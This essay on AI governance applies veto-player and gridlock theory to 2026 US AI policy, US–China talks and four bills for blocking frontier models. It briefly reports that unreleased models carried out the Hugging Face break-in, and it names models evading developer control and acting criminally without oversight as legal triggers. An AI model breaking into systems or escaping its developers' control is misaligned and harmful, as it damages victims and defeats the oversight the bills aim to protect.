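Tsebelis applies the idea of the core to judges and officials. If a court's reading of a law falls inside the core, at least one veto player will reject each proposed correction, so the reading stands. Adding a veto player enlarges the core, and so gives courts and agencies more discretion, unless the new player's preferences already fall within the range of the others'.

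Tsebelis and Garrett, in *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, place seven governments on a line from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. The European Commission or the Court of Justice moves first by applying or interpreting a law, and the governments can respond by passing a new one. If all seven must agree, they cannot overturn any outcome between 1 and 7. The Commission and the Court want more integration than any government, so they choose a point just short of 7. If five votes are enough, governments 1 to 5 can reverse anything beyond 5. If four are enough, the governments can always return to 4, and the Commission and the Court have no discretion.

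The earlier AI example, on the line from 0 to 10, works the same way. Suppose the operator's ideal point is 9 and it decides how widely to deploy a model. A joint board can order it to change that decision, but only if every member agrees. The operator has no seat on the board, and the regulator drafts the board's proposals.

| Board members and their ideal points | Core | Where the operator runs | What it ends up with if it tries 9 |
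|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator (4) | 4 only | 4 | 4 |
| Regulator, cloud host (7) | 4 to 7 | 7 | Just over 5 |
| Regulator, host, chip vendor (8) | 4 to 8 | 8 | Just over 7 |
| Regulator, host, vendor, employees (3) | 3 to 8 | 8 | Just over 7 |

A regulator acting alone can hold the operator to 4. If the host must also agree, the operator can run at 7, because the host will refuse to go any lower. The operator would do worse by running at 9, since the host would then accept anything above 5 and the regulator would propose a level just above 5. Adding the vendor as the third member of the board lets the operator run at 8, four points higher than under the regulator alone.

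Employees at 3 do not change the outcome. They would support any reduction the regulator wants, but under the current voting rule their support cannot replace the vendor's. If any three of the four members could order a correction, the employees, the regulator and the host could act without the vendor, and the operator could go no further than 7.

Tsebelis and Garrett assume that lawmakers can monitor their agents easily and overrule them quickly, and that agents dislike being overruled because it damages their reputation. None of this is safe to assume about frontier AI. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that most regulators lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers report or choose to share.

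An operator has more reason to overstep when correction is slow. Suppose the three-member board takes 90 days to notice a violation and agree on a response. An operator that stays at 8 is one point from its ideal of 9 throughout, while one that runs at 9 gets its ideal for 90 days and is then two points away. Overstepping is better for the operator if the model will be in service for less than 180 days, and developers often replace a frontier model within that time.

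### How well the result holds for courts and agencies

Tsebelis cites several studies that fit his prediction. Nicos Alivizatos found the most active judges in countries with many veto players. Susanne Lohmann found that the German central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two chambers of parliament. The European Court of Justice made its most important decisions while every government could still block new laws. Jenna Bednar, John Ferejohn and Geoffrey Garrett found that the court became less active after governments adopted majority voting.

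His American examples fit his argument less well. The Supreme Court ended legal segregation in schools and established a right to abortion, and Tsebelis argues it could do so because Congress and the President rarely act together. But both rulings interpreted the Constitution, so an ordinary law could not have reversed them even if every veto player had agreed. The Court itself withdrew the right to abortion in 2022.

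Lawmakers might limit officials' discretion in advance by writing detailed instructions into the law, but Tsebelis thinks lawmakers who disagree tend to write general laws that leave officials more room. Tsebelis and Garrett add that passing detailed instructions takes the same votes as correcting officials later. The EU has committees of national representatives that review how the Commission applies some laws, but about 80 per cent of EU legislation between 1987 and 1995 did not use them.

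Lawmakers could also refuse to pass laws that officials might stretch. Something like this happened to the European Commission before 1987, when it had wide discretion over how to apply European laws but deadlocked governments gave it few to apply. The same deadlock would not hold back an AI developer, because an agency needs a law before it can act, whereas in most countries a company can train and release a model unless a law forbids it.

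### When the world moves and the law does not

Unlike in the examples so far, an outcome can change even when nobody acts, because the world changes. The political scientist Keith Krehbiel's model of the US Congress shows when lawmakers can respond. Most bills need more than a simple majority, because 41 senators can block a vote and more than a third of either chamber can uphold the President's veto. The *pivots* are the members whose votes decide whether a bill clears these hurdles. The *gridlock interval* is the range of policies between the left pivot and the right pivot, and a law within it cannot be changed.

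Suppose the left pivot is at 4 on a scale of AI deployment, the median member at 6 and the right pivot at 8. A law that puts deployment at 5 is stuck, because the left pivot opposes any increase and the right pivot opposes any decrease. A law at 9.5 can be changed, because the right pivot prefers anything between 6.5 and 9.5 to the current law. The median member therefore proposes 6.5, and it passes.

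New technology can loosen a law even if Congress leaves it alone. If a law that once limited deployment to 5 now allows 7.5, the result is still inside the gridlock interval, so nobody can correct it, and an operator who prefers 9 has gained 2.5 points without lobbying. If the change had been large enough to reach 9.5, Congress would have brought deployment back to 6.5. A gradual loosening can therefore serve an operator better than a dramatic one.

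Political scientists call this *drift*, a term from Jacob Hacker's work on the American welfare state. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Hacker accepts that most social programmes resisted cuts but argues that they protected people less and less as society changed around them. In *Layering and Drift* (2005), Farrell reviews a related chapter by Hacker and warns that left-wingers are sometimes too confident about programmes such as Social Security. The many veto points in American government make it very hard to abolish such a programme, but its opponents can still stop lawmakers from updating it.

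Hacker and his colleague Paul Pierson later narrowed the definition of drift to exclude simple neglect. Under their definition, drift requires that policymakers know about alternatives and fail to adopt them, because of pressure from intense minority interests or because someone exploits a veto point.

AI rules with a fixed computation threshold, such as the FRONTIER Act's 10^26 operations, are exposed to drift. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of ability each year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take a quarter of that in two years, and its developer could fall outside the rule. But developers also spend more on training each year, so the rule might instead come to cover companies that Congress never had in mind. In either case, whoever benefits from the change only has to block an amendment to keep it.

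Drift can also provoke a reaction. Galvin and Hacker studied labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and argue that drift creates new interests and alliances that respond to the disruption but are also constrained by it. Only some of these efforts end in major reform. People harmed by drift in AI policy may take years to organise, while the developers that benefit already have lobbyists.

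### Why deadlocked legislators delegate

Legislators who cannot agree on a policy may still agree to let someone else adjust it. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, working paper 2012, journal version 2014) explains why. In its model, a law's outcome is the policy plus a shock. Between the first and second periods, the shock moves the outcome up or down by a known amount, with equal probability.

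In their example, which uses a separate line from the AI example, the left pivot is at 0, the right pivot is at 2 and the existing policy is at 1.5. The shock will move the outcome to 1 or 2. Each legislator's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal point, so they all dislike uncertainty.

If Congress does nothing, the left pivot loses 2.25 in the first period and expects to lose 2.5 in the second, a total of 4.75. The right pivot loses 0.25 and then expects to lose 0.5, a total of 0.75. If they instead give full authority to an agency whose ideal point is 1.45, the agency offsets the shock and delivers 1.45 in both periods. The left pivot's total loss falls to about 4.2 and the right pivot's to about 0.6, so both vote for delegation, although they could not agree on any change to the policy itself.

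Legislators cannot rely on a promise to make the adjustment themselves. If the shock moves the outcome up to 2, the right pivot has exactly what it wants and will refuse to move it back. An agency can make the adjustment because the same deadlock stops Congress from interfering. Callander and Krehbiel therefore treat an agency's freedom from Congress as an advantage, though many critics see it as a sign of a runaway bureaucracy.

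This works only if the agency's views are close to the existing policy. In the example, both pivots will grant full discretion only to an agency with an ideal point between about 1.39 and 1.54. They will delegate to other agencies between 1 and 2, but with limits on what those agencies may choose. Even where full discretion would pass, the median legislator often imposes limits to pull the outcome towards its own position, which makes the result less stable for everyone.

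The United States has no such agency for frontier AI. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation cannot require companies to hand over their models and depends on agreements that companies could abandon. This leaves most of the adjusting to the developers, whom legislators did not choose for their moderate views.

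If a developer with an ideal point of 3 takes the agency's place in the example, it can hold the outcome at 2, the edge of the gridlock interval, in both periods. The left pivot's total loss rises to 8, while the right pivot loses nothing and so has no reason to help the left pivot. Both pivots gained from delegating to a moderate agency, but only the right pivot gains from leaving the matter to the developer.

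### Presidents who act alone

A president can use deadlock in the same way. In *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, Moe and Howell argue that presidents can in effect make law on their own because the Constitution does not spell out this power. Presidents have good reason to keep exploiting this ambiguity, and Moe and Howell expect neither Congress nor the courts to stop them. Howell later reversed Krehbiel's model so that, as Foster (2019) describes it in *Intra Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action*, the President moves first and the others must respond.

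To cancel an order that a president wants to keep, Congress must pass a law over his veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will be 11 senators and up to 31 representatives short.

Congress's ability to restrain presidents may depend on its resources. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower studied executive orders over more than a century. They found that presidents who faced an opposing Congress issued fewer orders only when Congress had the staff and money to resist, which it lacked in the early twentieth century. This qualifies Moe and Howell's pessimism, though presidents also act alone in ways that a count of executive orders leaves out, such as an export-control letter from the Commerce Secretary.

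Congress has less capacity to assess AI than its size suggests. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions, and it has no laboratory for testing models. Members who wanted to challenge a claim that a model was dangerous or safe would have to rely on the executive branch, the developer or outside experts.

Presidents who act alone also run a risk, because the next president can undo the order just as easily. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Trump revoked it one year and 82 days later, on his first day back in office. According to the same newsletter article, no model had yet reached the order's threshold.

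### Vetocracy and federal AI policy in 2026

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama coined the word *vetocracy* for a system in which so many people can block decisions that nobody can govern effectively. He applies it to the United States. An extreme case was the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, where a single deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers paid deputies to use this power, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves.

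Federal AI policy in 2026 resembles a vetocracy in some ways. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have required developers to give 45 days of access to new models before release. Sponsors can try to bypass one opposed senator, but that takes Senate floor time and usually 60 votes. Until such a bill passes, developers can release a model without giving anyone access to it first, so deadlock favours them.

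The White House dropped the first version of its safety order after Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks reportedly intervened. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* treats this as a case of powerful actors vetoing a plan overnight. Sacks reportedly called the order "unnecessary", and Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

An executive order needs only the President's signature, so in Tsebelis's terms there was only one veto player. The executives had no power to refuse the order themselves, but they persuaded the President to refuse it. OpenAI supported the order, according to the newsletter, so the companies did not agree among themselves. The episode is better evidence that a single decision-maker is easy to lobby than that the system has too many vetoes. A vetocracy would explain why Congress did not pass the same rule instead.

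On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies therefore still decide what to train and when to release it. An auditor may find a problem, but the accord gives no outsider a legal right to stop the work.

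In an earlier voluntary scheme, the White House persuaded sixteen AI companies to make safety commitments in 2023 and 2024. When researchers scored them in 2025, the average was 52 per cent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting their model weights, according to the newsletter. The researchers relied on public information, so a company that protected its weights without saying so would also have scored zero. The low scores therefore mean that outsiders could not confirm that companies had kept their promises, a serious weakness in a scheme that depends on trust.

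### When the government is the one that gains

The executive also has room to act. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that AI companies have taken on more and more duties in 2026 while the government's powers remain undefined. It argues that the executive can declare a model dangerous without a specific statute, a threshold or published reasons. The institute fears that a president could use this power against a company whose models he considers "too woke", and so punish expression that the First Amendment protects.

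The export controls that shut down Fable 5 are its main example. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force and the Defense Department's technology chief, has said the government would probably use them again against a company that does not "cooperate". The Cato Institute suggests that a voluntary agreement could then become a form of pressure, since companies would sign to avoid undefined penalties.

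The objection goes too far in claiming that companies have no recourse, since Anthropic and Legion both went to court. But it is largely right about export controls, at least. Lutnick's letter gave no reasons, Legion's case over the export controls ended without a ruling, and the 2018 export-control law exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, though a company could still bring a constitutional claim.

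Courts also restrain a government only when someone brings a case. Engst, Wittig and colleagues dispute Tsebelis's view that the other players usually absorb a constitutional court. In their model, a court becomes a veto player once a plaintiff brings a law before it. If that is right, a president's discretion depends partly on whether the companies he regulates are willing to sue him. A developer that wants government contracts, or the government's approval for its next release, has a reason not to sue.

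The government may itself be an operator. When the Defense Department runs a model on a classified network, the department decides each day how to use it, and Congress has to pass a law to stop a use that the department considers lawful. The President, who commands the department, can veto the bill. The earlier result then applies to officials, who can go as far as the most permissive player whose consent is needed to correct them will allow, and here that player is their own superior.

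### What deadlock prevents

Steven Callander defends American deadlock in *Cheer Up, Americans! Gridlock and Bureaucrats Actually Improve Our Politics*, an interview with Andrews (2015). He says the system stops many bad things from happening, though also many good ones, because nobody has enough power to make big changes alone. He cites America's wealth as a sign that the system has worked, but concedes that it is hard to tell whether the country would have done better without it. The country's wealth is weak evidence for the system, since many things made it rich.

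His first point does apply to AI, because some of the laws that deadlock prevents would make matters worse. A Congress that could easily impose strict safety tests could just as easily abolish the states' powers over AI or exempt a favoured company from the rules.

Deadlock also protects an operator that wants to be cautious. In the example with the board, suppose a developer becomes worried and moves from 8 to 5. The host and the vendor would prefer wider deployment, but the regulator, at 4, will refuse to order it, so the developer can stay at 5 for as long as it likes. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, no rival, customer or official could easily have forced them to continue. Discretion gives an operator's own judgement more weight, so its effect depends on whether that judgement is good.

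The case for leaving developers this much freedom would be stronger if they were accountable for how they used it. Callander and Krehbiel's moderate agency is bound by the law that created it, and legislators know its views when they vote to delegate. Nobody outside a company chooses its chief executive for his views on deployment, and he can move from 5 back to 8 without explaining why.

### Deadlock between the United States and China

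An international agreement on AI needs the consent of each government it would bind, so every major state is a veto player. Without an agreement, each carries on under its own rules. Chatham House described this deadlock before the United States and China held talks in September 2026. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it gains little from accepting international limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. As a result, neither government would sign an agreement that others could enforce.

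In September the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the US announced a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). That does not contradict Chatham House, because talking requires no inspections. Suppose inspection regimes are ranked from 0 (no inspections) to 10 (full access to weights and training records), and the status quo is 0, China's ideal point is 1 and the US's is 2. China accepts anything up to 2 and the US anything up to 4, so the winset runs from 0 to 2. If inspectors need at least 5 to detect a hidden training run, the two governments can reach many agreements, but none that either could verify. The positions are invented, but they show how diplomacy can progress while verification remains deadlocked.

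Adding more countries does not help when everyone must agree. In the example, the winset would stay at 0 to 2 if a country at 6 joined the talks. Chatham House warns that the United Nations, which works by consensus, may settle on the lowest common denominator. Many governments with no frontier developers are also reluctant to demand strict rules because they want access to American or Chinese technology.

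Deadlock mainly benefits the American and Chinese organisations that run the largest training clusters, along with any government that wants to use their models without foreign inspection. The American and Chinese governments can also each cite the other as a reason not to restrain their own developers, even when they could do so alone.

Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. In the example, each government would accept inspections at 5 only if its ideal point rose above 2.5. A serious accident might raise both ideal points that far, but it might also convince one government that it had to control the technology first.

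## How could the power to block be designed?

A law that lets someone block an AI system also determines which side benefits when the people in charge cannot agree. Its drafters have to choose who holds the power, what it covers, what triggers it, what happens if nobody decides, how long a block lasts and who can override it. Four American proposals differ on these points, and none was law in early December 2026.

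### The proposals

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There are no public reports of a hearing since. Democrats take over the committee in January (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress begins, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

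Anthropic began showing lawmakers its own draft bill in October. In November the law firm behind Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described it as an early, private draft, one of several in circulation. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have written another, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

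Amodei's outline of 30 November sets out principles but includes no bill text. It calls for risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in decisions about exporting advanced chips to China and other adversaries. It has come closest to becoming law as part of the pending defence bill. The table describes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026.

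| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's outline | AI Overwatch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The Commerce Secretary | A government agency | Congress |
| What it covers | Release and use | Training, release and internal use | Unsafe models, and new models' work on their successors | Chip exports to adversaries |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage | The same scale of harm, from more causes | Failed tests; the wait is automatic | A proposed export licence |
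| If nobody decides | The model keeps running | The model keeps running | The wait ends after 60 to 90 days | The export goes ahead after 30 days |
| How long a block lasts | Up to the judge | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | 60 to 90 days, longer if an agency extends it | Permanent for that licence |
| Who can override | A higher court | A federal court | Not specified | The President, by veto |

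### Who holds the power

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department must first find an imminent risk and then persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. Because a running model keeps running unless the judge agrees to suspend it, the judge is an extra veto player who protects the status quo.

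The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary alone. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI security but does not need that official's agreement. Judges can review the order only after it has taken effect.

If the court case takes 30 days, the developer can keep its model running during that time under Anthropic's draft but not under the Act. Judges can issue temporary orders much faster, so the difference may be small when the danger is obvious. It would matter more in a disputed case such as Fable 5's. The judge is still a useful safeguard, because a president can dismiss a Commerce Secretary but not a judge.

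Both proposals also stop other federal bodies from acting on the same grounds. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the Secretary's orders as the only federal means of restricting a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from conflicting demands from several agencies, but it also means that no other federal official can restrict a model on those grounds if the Secretary is unwilling to act.

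Under both proposals, outside evaluators can issue warnings and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce, but they cannot block anything themselves. The Act gives them a reason to warn early, because an evaluator can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an evaluator.

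### What the power covers

An order under the FRONTIER Act could restrict training, release or internal use, completely or only for certain people and purposes. Internal use matters because unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the blocked model's outputs. However, it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not stop a competitor that had copied the model independently.

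Press accounts of Anthropic's draft describe a power to block release and use, but the ban on action by other agencies also covers development. If the draft's wording matches those accounts, no federal body could halt a training run because of catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act offers little protection against drift, because the Under Secretary may raise its computation threshold by regulation but not lower it. Only Congress could extend the Act to dangerous models trained with less computation.

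The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The Secretary could therefore stop a company from running a model but could not use this power against a dangerous, lawful military use of the same model.

### The trigger

If the trigger for a block is hard to meet, the blocker can rarely act. Anthropic's draft bill requires the danger to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI conduct without meaningful human oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

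Baker Botts notes that no AI incident has yet caused more than $1 billion in damage. The triggers concern future harm, so officials could still issue an order, but this record suggests they could rarely do so. A model with a 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths. Whether that risk is "imminent" is a matter of judgement, and the developer would presumably argue that it isn't.

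The Act would give officials much more information than power to act on it. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of incident developers must report, including loss of control over a model, require no harm. Commerce would learn of the loss of control but could issue an order only if it also found an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent evaluation and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

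Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so companies could continue dangerous work with official approval. Amodei's waiting period partly avoids this problem because it applies to every new frontier model without requiring proof that the model is dangerous.

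### What happens if nobody decides

Governments already use both defaults, sometimes for the same product. In the United States, a drug company can begin human trials 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the agency approves it.

The default determines whether an added veto player restrains the operator or shields it. In a hypothetical example, a panel reviews a training run every month, and its three members will accept a serious accident risk of up to 2, 5 and 10 per cent respectively. If the run stops by default, it continues only when every member votes to renew it, so the risk must be no more than 2 per cent. If the run continues by default, it stops only when every member votes against it, so the risk must exceed 10 per cent.

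| Panel members' limits | Highest risk allowed if silence stops the run | Highest risk allowed if silence lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5% and 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 5%, 10% and 2% | 2% | 10% |

With one member, the default makes no difference as long as that member votes. Adding the permissive second member doubles the permitted risk if silence lets the run continue, but changes nothing if silence stops it. Adding the cautious third member changes the limit only if silence stops the run. The most cautious member therefore sets the limit when silence stops the run, and the most permissive member sets it when silence lets the run continue. A majority vote by all three would set the limit at 5 per cent under either default.

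Vacancies can also block action. The Federal Election Commission has six seats and needs four votes to pursue a complaint, so a tie or too many empty seats protects the accused. If a panel had to renew every training run, its failure to act would instead stop the developer. The federal government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, and if that had closed the panel, every run due for renewal in that time would have stopped, whatever its risk.

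In all four proposals, the activity goes ahead if officials do nothing. Amodei's outline comes closest to blocking by default because it imposes a wait first. But an agency that is deadlocked or short of staff cannot extend the wait, and the developer can proceed once it ends.

### How long a block lasts

Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To replace it with a final order, the Secretary must make a written finding while the provisional order is still in force. The final order lasts 90 days, so the two together can last 135 days before the Secretary has to make a new finding. The Secretary cannot reissue a provisional order without materially different facts.

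An expiry date moves bargaining power towards the developer. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 had no end date, so Anthropic could not just wait for it to expire. Under the Act, a developer that doubted the Secretary could justify a final order might wait 45 days and concede nothing, though waiting would still be expensive for a company with a popular model. The Secretary would also have to lift the order early once the developer had met its conditions or the risk had passed.

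Amodei's waiting period is different because it is meant to slow a process down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. If each new model has to wait before helping to build the next, the length of the wait caps the number of generations in a year. Anthropic's own 14-day rule would allow up to 26, a 60-day wait 6 and a 90-day wait 4. Training and testing also take time, so the real numbers would be lower.

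Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers even the longer waits "too fast". He has a point, because the cap limits the number of generations but not how much better each one is. Four large improvements in a year could add up to more progress than the whole industry makes now.

### Who can override

The FRONTIER Act lets a developer demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary has to justify the order. The developer can then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Congress receives a copy of each order but has no vote on it.

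The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress only a weak veto. Two committees would have 30 days to review a licence, but Congress could block it only by passing a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Congress cannot easily avoid the presidential veto, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions without presenting a measure to the President. A president whose department approved the sale would probably veto the resolution, and 34 senators would be enough to uphold that veto. Congress has reviewed arms sales under a similar rule for decades and has never blocked one this way.

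American nuclear law offers an alternative. An ordinary agreement to share civilian nuclear technology takes effect unless Congress votes it down, but an agreement that waives any of the standard conditions needs a vote in favour. If Congress applied the second rule to sales of the most powerful chips, either chamber could block a sale by not approving it.

### Nuclear treaties, ethics boards and export licences

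Sahoo and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls as evidence that vetoes can restrain dangerous technology. The veto they propose would not restrict inquiry or publication. A committee would act only on set triggers, including military use and the surveillance of marginalised groups. The committee would allow appeals and protect its members from retaliation, and representatives of affected communities would have the same voting power as technical experts.

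Their nuclear example relies mainly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency can report a violation, but stopping it depends on other governments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following month and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency's AI equivalent would be closer to an outside evaluator who must warn Commerce than to a veto player.

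The procedure of research ethics boards is a much closer precedent. In the United States, most federally funded research on people needs a board's prior consent, so by default a study does not start. The board can also suspend a study that breaks its conditions, and the university's managers cannot overrule a refusal. But under federal rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. Military use of research results is such an effect, so the precedent supports the form of Sahoo and colleagues' veto but not its application to military use.

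Export controls stop transfers by default, since a controlled product cannot leave without a licence. But the agencies that advise Commerce on a licence have 30 days to object, and the government treats silence as agreement. The larger problem is that export controls give the veto to a government, which can use it to keep technology from foreign armies, while Sahoo and colleagues also want researchers and communities to be able to refuse their own country's military. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows how hard a government may fight such a refusal.

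### Rules written by the firms they bind

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, supports many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He notes that the company has backed only one federal bill, its own draft, which leaves out most of what Amodei's essay recommends. Amodei, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants a federal bill to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, but the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

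Some features of the draft do not specially favour Anthropic. Its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion resemble those in California's law and match those in the FRONTIER Act. The draft also would not obviously burden small competitors if it follows the framework Anthropic published in June, which covers only developers of very large models that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic's interest is clearer in the requirement for a judge's order and the limits on other agencies, both of which make a model harder to stop. As a test, Bullock suggests that others write the strong bill Amodei describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

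### An unchecked regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets five conditions for any intervention, one of which is to avoid a regulator that is easy to misuse.

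The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this objection through written reasons, expiry dates and court review. It clearly improves on the undefined powers that the Cato Institute criticises. The bill's main weakness is that its exclusive procedure applies only to orders based on imminent catastrophic risk. A government could try to avoid the limits by giving a different reason, such as export control. A stronger bill would also prevent this for models already on the market.

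### Rivals abroad

Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait set American companies back 90 days and Chinese companies lost no time, the lead would disappear after two to four generations. American companies should lose less than that, because they could still sell the model during the wait, use it for other work and, if the law copied Anthropic's rule, use it for safety research. Chinese developers that learn from American models would also have less to copy. Amodei wants tighter chip controls to protect the lead, including the AI Overwatch Act, but that act's veto would add little because Congress could seldom use it.

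Sahoo and colleagues' paper contains a toy model of this competition. Each organisation chooses a level of restraint between 0 and 1, and gains more from ignoring the rules when its competitors are restrained. With the paper's default values, the best response to competitors' average restraint *r̄* is (0.3 − 0.8*r̄*)/1.2. Every organisation therefore settles at 0.15, and if competitors' average restraint rises above 0.375, the best response is no restraint. A binding rule fixes the problem only for the organisations it covers. An American law could stop Google from gaining while Anthropic waits, but could not stop a Chinese laboratory from doing so.

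### A ban

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Amodei opposes even a pause.

Under a ban, an official would still have to decide when a model counts as superintelligent, and would have much of the discretion that critics fear in a regulator. The temporary pause is more interesting because blocking federal rules, which now lets development continue, would instead keep it stopped. Developers would then have a strong reason to help write rules that Congress could pass. But supporters of a permanent halt would gain from deadlock and could hold out against even sensible rules.

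Congress would first have to enact the pause under today's default. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that this takes 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who opposes binding AI rules. He thinks whistleblower protections, incident reporting and perhaps kill switches could attract enough votes to override a veto, but he does not include a ban.
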